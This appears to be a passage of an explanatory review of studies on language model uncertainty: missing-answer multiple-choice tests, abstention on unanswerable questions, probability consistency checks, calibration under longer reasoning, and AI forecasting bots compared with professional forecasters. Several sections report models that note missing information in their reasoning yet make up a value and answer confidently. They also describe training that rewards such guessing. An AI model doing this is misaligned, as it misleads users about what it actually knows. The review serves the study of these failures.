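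Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from ruling out options. They gave each model five questions about the same passage, with all 20 options in a single list, so that it couldn't compare just the four options written for each question. Accuracy fell by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model. Elimination may therefore explain much of a weak model's failure but less of a strong one's.

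Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tried to exclude lucky guesses. They used 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, and counted only those the model had answered correctly every time they asked. They then deleted the right option and allowed the model to abstain. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19% and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 9%.

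The wording "none of these" does not seem to cause the models' errors. *LANTERN* (2026) found that replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly improved most models' accuracy on most benchmarks. Accuracy fell sharply only when the phrase replaced the right answer.

Ambiguous questions are a more serious worry. Bedi's team discarded 32 of their 100 questions, and a test that isn't checked for ambiguity may count a defensible second-best treatment as an error. Afrasyab ran into a related problem after removing the patient descriptions and making "not enough information" the right answer. The models still gave a diagnosis or treatment 10% to 20% of the time on MedQA and 86% to 92% of the time on another collection, MedMCQA. Afrasyab attributes the higher rate to the test, because many MedMCQA questions can be answered without the description.

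A model may also have good reason to doubt its own answer when that answer isn't among the options. A student who works out each answer before looking at the options might be right 90% of the time, with half of her wrong answers not among the options. If she can't find her answer and only one question in 1,000 lacks a right option, there is a 2% chance that this is such a question, and she should assume that she has made a mistake. If half the questions lack a right option, the chance is 95%. Ordinary exams rarely leave out the right option, so a model that picks the most plausible remaining option may be applying a rule that is sensible for those exams to a test where right options are often missing.

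If this explanation is right, a warning should help, and Kim and Jung found that it does. They compared three sets of instructions, all of which said that a wrong choice would lose points. The second also mentioned uncertainty, and the third told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option on questions it had previously always answered correctly.

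| Model (2026 test) | Penalty only | Uncertainty mentioned | Told to abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Mentioning uncertainty helped three of the models and made the other three slightly or considerably worse. The specific warning helped all six. Unlike a general reminder to be careful, the warning tells the model what might be wrong. Every model still chose some wrong options after the warning, so habits from ordinary exams cannot fully explain the errors.

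Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from one point to two made almost no difference. A right answer earned four points, so a guess was worth making if its chance of being right was above 1 in 5 with the smaller penalty, or above 1 in 3 with the larger one. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time with the smaller penalty and 13.2% with the larger one. Either the models had very high confidence in their wrong choices, or they ignored the penalty.

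### Printing "none" on the list

Eltahir and colleagues also deleted the right answers to two of the five questions in each group, and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. They then asked the same questions one at a time, first with instructions that still allowed "none" and then with "none of these" printed among the options. They ran the tests in September 2026 with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table shows how often five of the 11 models answered a question whose right answer was missing.

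| Model | Shared list | Separate questions, "none" in the instructions | Separate questions, "none" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 57% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 78% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 46% |

Qwen3-8B was allowed to reject the options in all three versions, but it almost never did so until "none of these" was listed as an option. Listing it also made ten of the 11 models reject more lists that did contain the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of these mistaken rejections rose from 0% to 19%. A printed catch-all is clearly easier for a model to use than one it has to supply itself, so Bedi's test, which printed one, probably overstates how well models would detect a missing answer without it.

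A model can abstain often even when the right answer is among the options, so a high abstention rate does not prove that it has detected a missing answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight current models 194 questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They asked every question both with the right answer and with a wrong one in its place. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36% to 47%) and ChatGPT Astra (from 63% to 74%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained in either case.

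Astra abstained on 74% of the questions when the right answer was missing, but most of these were questions it also declined when the right answer was present. With the right answer present, Astra answered 37% of the time and was right in roughly nine cases out of ten, so it seems to have been good at declining questions it couldn't answer. Removing the right answer raised its rate of wrong answers from about 3% to 26%, so on most of the questions it could answer, it switched to a wrong option instead of abstaining. Language models wrote and checked these questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. But the questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

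### Questions with missing information

In all these tests except Afrasyab's second one and part of MetaMedQA, the question has an answer that the model could work out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also covers questions where it could not. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some whose answers nobody knows. A typical question is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

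They tested 20 models, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on the extended reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1, a version also trained in extended reasoning. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average than the originals. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the training had made them more accurate.

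Giving s1.1 more time to reason also failed to make it abstain more often on unanswerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the length of its reasoning between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). With longer reasoning it solved more of the answerable problems, but on one dataset it abstained less often on the unanswerable ones. Results for o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubts while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

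This seems to contradict Bedi's results, in which the reasoning models did best, but the difference may come from the kind of question. Careful reasoning about the newborn leads to "Reassurance", which the model can then detect is missing from the options. The question about the dog can't be answered without its weight, so a model that keeps reasoning until it has an answer must make up a weight.

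Training probably encourages this. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the Tülu models, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention got worse at the stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. If a model earns a reward for the right number and nothing for pointing out that the number is unknowable, guessing is the better policy. An instruction describing when not to answer improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the models had some ability to abstain that they weren't using.

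*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reported that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often leave this out of their answers. Li and Gu found the same gap in Qwen3 models in *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026). In one of their problems, the model must find the price of a 36-minute call from a payphone that charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the price of the first 16 minutes is missing. Even when Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that something was missing, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

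Without any instruction to abstain, Qwen3-4B abstained correctly on 47% of the unanswerable questions in Li and Gu's tests. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised this to 75%. Li and Gu then trained the model on the payphone problem alone. The model wrote many answers, and they adjusted it so that its choice of each next word came closer to that of an identical copy given the instruction. After ten rounds, the model abstained correctly on 86% of unanswerable questions without the instruction, including questions about history and graduate-level science. It solved slightly fewer of the answerable questions, 87% instead of 91%. Training on a version of the problem that included the missing price brought no improvement.

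Training on one problem could hardly have taught the model to detect missing information in so many subjects. The model could evidently do that already, and the training changed what it did after detecting a gap. The trained model used about half as many words on unanswerable questions as it had before, so this repair doesn't depend on longer reasoning. None of the 2026 experiments repeats the comparison of large models before and after reasoning training, so the 24% figure may not hold for current models.

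Scientific agents also do better when they have an explicit option to decline to answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* also tested Claude agents on its biology questions with an added option stating that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 chose that option in 59% of the runs with the evidence withdrawn and in none of the runs with the original data.

Patients do not usually offer a list of possible answers or say that declining to answer is allowed, so Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. For each response, models from the other three companies judged whether it acknowledged that information was missing. They judged that Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident answer 8% of the time, Grok 4.3 21%, GPT-5.5 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%. The deletion did not always remove essential information, since 14 of the 33 shortened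 conversations that Afrasyab examined were still answerable. The judges may also have been too generous. An independent clinician graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them and approved of 52%, while the four judging models approved of between 66% and 84%.

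## Language models that check and revise their own probabilities

A language model can give bad probabilities even when nothing is missing from the question. Asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent can reveal this, even to someone who doesn't know the right answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a government will call an early election, and 0.5 that the opposition will win if it does. The model should then give a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 that the government will call an early election and the opposition will win it. If it answers 0.4 and will bet on either side at its own probabilities, a bettor can make a Dutch book against it. The table shows the bettor's gain or loss in dollars.

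| Bettor's trade | No early election | Opposition loses | Opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for $40 a ticket that pays $100 if the opposition wins an early election | +40 | +40 | −60 |
| Buys for $30 a ticket that pays $50 if there is an early election | −30 | +20 | +20 |
| Buys for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if the opposition wins, with a refund if there is no early election | 0 | −50 | +50 |
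| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

### Ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules of this kind. They took questions about future events, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and put each question to the model separately. They scored each set of answers by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market that used those answers as prices. A model fails a check if the score is 0.01 or more, roughly the score for giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The election answers score 0.011, so they narrowly fail. Small inconsistencies pass because a model's answer to the same question often changes slightly between runs.

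They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They also calculated each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check on the website questions, and how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores across the models, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

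| Rule | o1-mini failed | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
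| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "A and B" equals A times "B given A" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same multiplication rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals its average over B and not-B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Following the multiplication rules was most closely linked to accuracy, perhaps because these rules are hard to satisfy without knowing something about how events depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could pass the checks on opposites, rewording and averages by answering 0.5 to everything. It would fail the multiplication rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

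The comparison covers only eight models from 2024, some with more than one style of prompt, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. But general ability doesn't seem to explain the whole link, because the models' error rates on a standard test of college-level knowledge correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

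Current models are probably more consistent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". De Neufville works with a company that builds such forecasters and is reporting from experience, not from a test.

### Making the answers consistent

Consistent models forecast better, so making a model's forecasts consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model a question and some related ones, then replaced its forecasts with the consistent probabilities a bettor would choose to guarantee the largest profit. In the election example, it would replace 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35.

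The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. In the election example, as with Savage's coin tosses, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong, so removing it may not improve accuracy. If 0.6 and 0.5 were good estimates and only 0.4 was bad, the program improved the bad estimate but made the two good ones worse. A logical inductor also removes opportunities for bettors to profit, but its traders make money by predicting what a theorem prover will publish. The program has no such source of new information about the election.

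Even after the adjustment, the answers are not fully consistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program changes the first answer to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third, so the first two answers are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the adjustment reduced such gaps in the experiments, but each repetition requires asking the model many more questions.

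### Predictable changes of mind

On average, a coherent forecaster expects its later probability to equal its current one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step, while a separate GPT-4o judge read the reasoning and estimated a probability after each step. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

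change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero if the starting point can't be used to predict the change. If M is 0.1, an answer that starts at 0.8 moves up on average by 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.3.

The questions came from forecasting websites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from decisions about which papers to accept for an AI conference. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. The models' reasoning therefore tended to strengthen their initial views, especially on matters of opinion.

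Instructing the models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average score over all the tests was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 without any, which was not a significant difference. Debate between two copies of a model had mixed effects. On the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores with debate differed significantly from zero. On the conference papers, 13 of the 18 scores were higher with debate than without it.

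A positive score does not always mean the reasoning is faulty. A cautious model might start at 0.6 on questions where the answer is "yes" 80% of the time, and at 0.4 where it is "yes" 20% of the time. If reasoning moved these answers to 0.8 and 0.2, the model's score would be strongly positive even though every change was an improvement. On the forecasting questions, He and colleagues found evidence against this explanation, since scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. At a score of 0.04, the forecasts were typically worse than answering 0.5 every time. They found no such link for the conference papers.

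The test also doesn't measure coherence alone. The coin watcher conditionalises perfectly but would fail it, because both of its hypotheses are false. When its credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is 0.8, the next flip moves that credence to 0.89 or 0.67, which average 0.78 because the coin is fair. From 0.2, the credence rises on average to 0.22. These two starting points give a score of about −0.07, similar in size to the models' scores but opposite in sign. The coin watcher expects no change on average, so the test has detected its false beliefs about the coin, much as a calibration check would.

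Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how persuasive the reasoning was to that model. Two people who rated samples of the reasoning mostly agreed with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each covered only about 20 problems.

### Copying an ideal Bayesian

He et al. studied only changes that come from thinking. Other researchers have given models new evidence and compared their responses with Bayes' rule, with mixed results. He et al. cite one experiment in which models started with a biased prior but updated much as a Bayesian would when they saw enough coin flips, and another that led researchers to reject the idea that models learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

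Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that models did not properly update their estimates of a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. Their remedy, Bayesian teaching, was to train the models to copy the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Suppose an assistant recommends flights to a user who is equally likely to want the cheapest or the shortest flight, and who chooses accordingly 80% of the time. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 that the user wants short flights. That rises to 0.8 if the user picks the short flight, and to 0.94 after a second such choice. The assistant's first recommendation is a guess, and will often be wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that models learned better from the Bayesian's recommendations, including the wrong ones, than from the correct answers.

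A likely reason is that the correct answer in the first round cannot be inferred from anything the assistant has seen, so training on it rewards a confident guess. The Bayesian's recommendations change only when the evidence does, so the model can learn from them how much to infer from each choice.

The model also inherits any gap in the teacher's hypotheses. If a user wants to avoid early departures but the teacher's hypotheses cover only price and duration, the teacher will attribute every choice to one or the other, and the model will learn to do the same.

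### Does longer reasoning improve confidence?

A model can also state how confident it is in an answer, and researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes these statements more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same four families. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for an ordinary Qwen model and 4 points for a reasoning version.

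Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On another set of questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, even though it got 57% right and the counterpart got 64%.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models often reported more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The models became more overconfident as the researchers raised the amount of reasoning from low to medium to high.

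The two findings are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already do. Calibration may improve with the first stretch of reasoning but not with more. Yoon and colleagues found some support for this when they added the word "Wait" to the end of models' reasoning to make them continue, and the extra reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

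Part of Mei and colleagues' evidence is also hard to interpret. They found that with more reasoning, the models became much more confident on the questions they got wrong, but this can happen without loss of calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 60% confident in half of its answers and gets 30 of those right, and 90% confident in the other half and gets 45 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in its 25 wrong answers is 66%. If more reasoning makes it 90% confident in every answer and it gets 90 right, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its average confidence in its wrong answers rises to 90% because it has corrected most of the mistakes it was unsure about.

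Both groups also tested whether reasoning about its own confidence helps a model. Mei and colleagues gave a model its earlier reasoning, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state its confidence again without changing the answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of a Qwen reasoning model's thinking and asked for its confidence again. On the trivia questions, removing the part where it assessed its confidence widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4 points to 6. Removing the parts where it explored other answers or went back over its steps widened the gap to 16 points. So the model's confidence became more accurate mainly because it considered other possible answers, and much less because it reflected on how confident to be.

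Models without special training also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of such exploratory reasoning. For one GLM model, the gap on trivia questions fell from 15 points to 3.

On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and gave 85%, far too small a drop given the mismatch. This pattern bears on the experiments with missing answers.

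Newer evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI bots. In spring 2026 it entered eight models twice each, once with standard reasoning and once with more. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If the pairs were independent, a result this consistent would happen by chance once in 256 times, but they were not fully independent because every bot faced the same questions. The results suggest that longer reasoning gives current models better probabilities for real events, though the scores combine calibration with knowledge of the subject and so don't show which improved.

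### Level with professional forecasters

The best bots now forecast about as well as teams of skilled people. Metaculus compares ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters by taking a combined forecast from each team. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

so a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season.

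| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 60% chance to an event that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

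The teams may still differ in skill, because they shared only 99 questions in spring 2026 and the result was consistent with a true average anywhere from −4.9 to 2.4. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had only an hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Copying has been a problem elsewhere. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on a benchmark that includes questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions were easy to settle from existing databases and that some models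 might just be repeating market prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse on market questions than the market price they were given. None clearly beat it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A median of superforecasters' forecasts also failed to beat the price, so results on the market questions are little evidence of how well people or AI systems would forecast without a market price.

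### What the best bots do differently

Metaculus also surveyed the people who built the bots and compared their answers with the scores of about 40 bots from the spring tournament. The table gives the correlation between some of the methods and a bot's average score.

| What the bot or its maker did | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
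| Read web pages directly | +0.33 |
| Spent more hours on development | +0.32 |
| Estimated base rates explicitly | +0.02 |
| Had a model criticise its own forecasts | −0.07 |
| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Pushed forecasts towards 0 or 100% | −0.30 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after adjusting for the 33 features that Metaculus tested, and builders who use one good method may also use others. More controlled comparisons give better evidence about some of these methods.

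The choice of model matters, since Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt and their scores varied widely. GPT-5.1 came first and the newer GPT-5.2 third. A good model is no longer enough to win, however. The best of these simple bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The bots that overtook them had more elaborate software for research and forecasting, and every one of the ten best whose builders answered the survey used GPT-5.2 or a later version.

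The choice of search tool had less effect than one might expect. Eleven of Metaculus's bots used DeepSeek R1 with different research setups. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2, and the bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the second-best. DeepSeek R1 was an old model by then, and a better one might make more use of what it finds. The survey's positive figure for reading web pages is consistent with this but does not establish it.

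Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. After an earlier tournament, Metaculus recommended combining several forecasts, so the negative figure in the newer survey is surprising. The survey compares bots that do and don't combine their own forecasts, and these bots may differ in many other ways.

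No evidence suggests that self-criticism explains the bots' success. Metaculus's own bots all used the same prompt, so they don't directly test whether self-criticism helps. The eight models that did better with more reasoning all used this prompt, which makes a model describe what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no", and one way it could be "yes". Like the reasoning that improved calibration in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, these steps direct the model's attention to what might happen in the world rather than to its own reliability.
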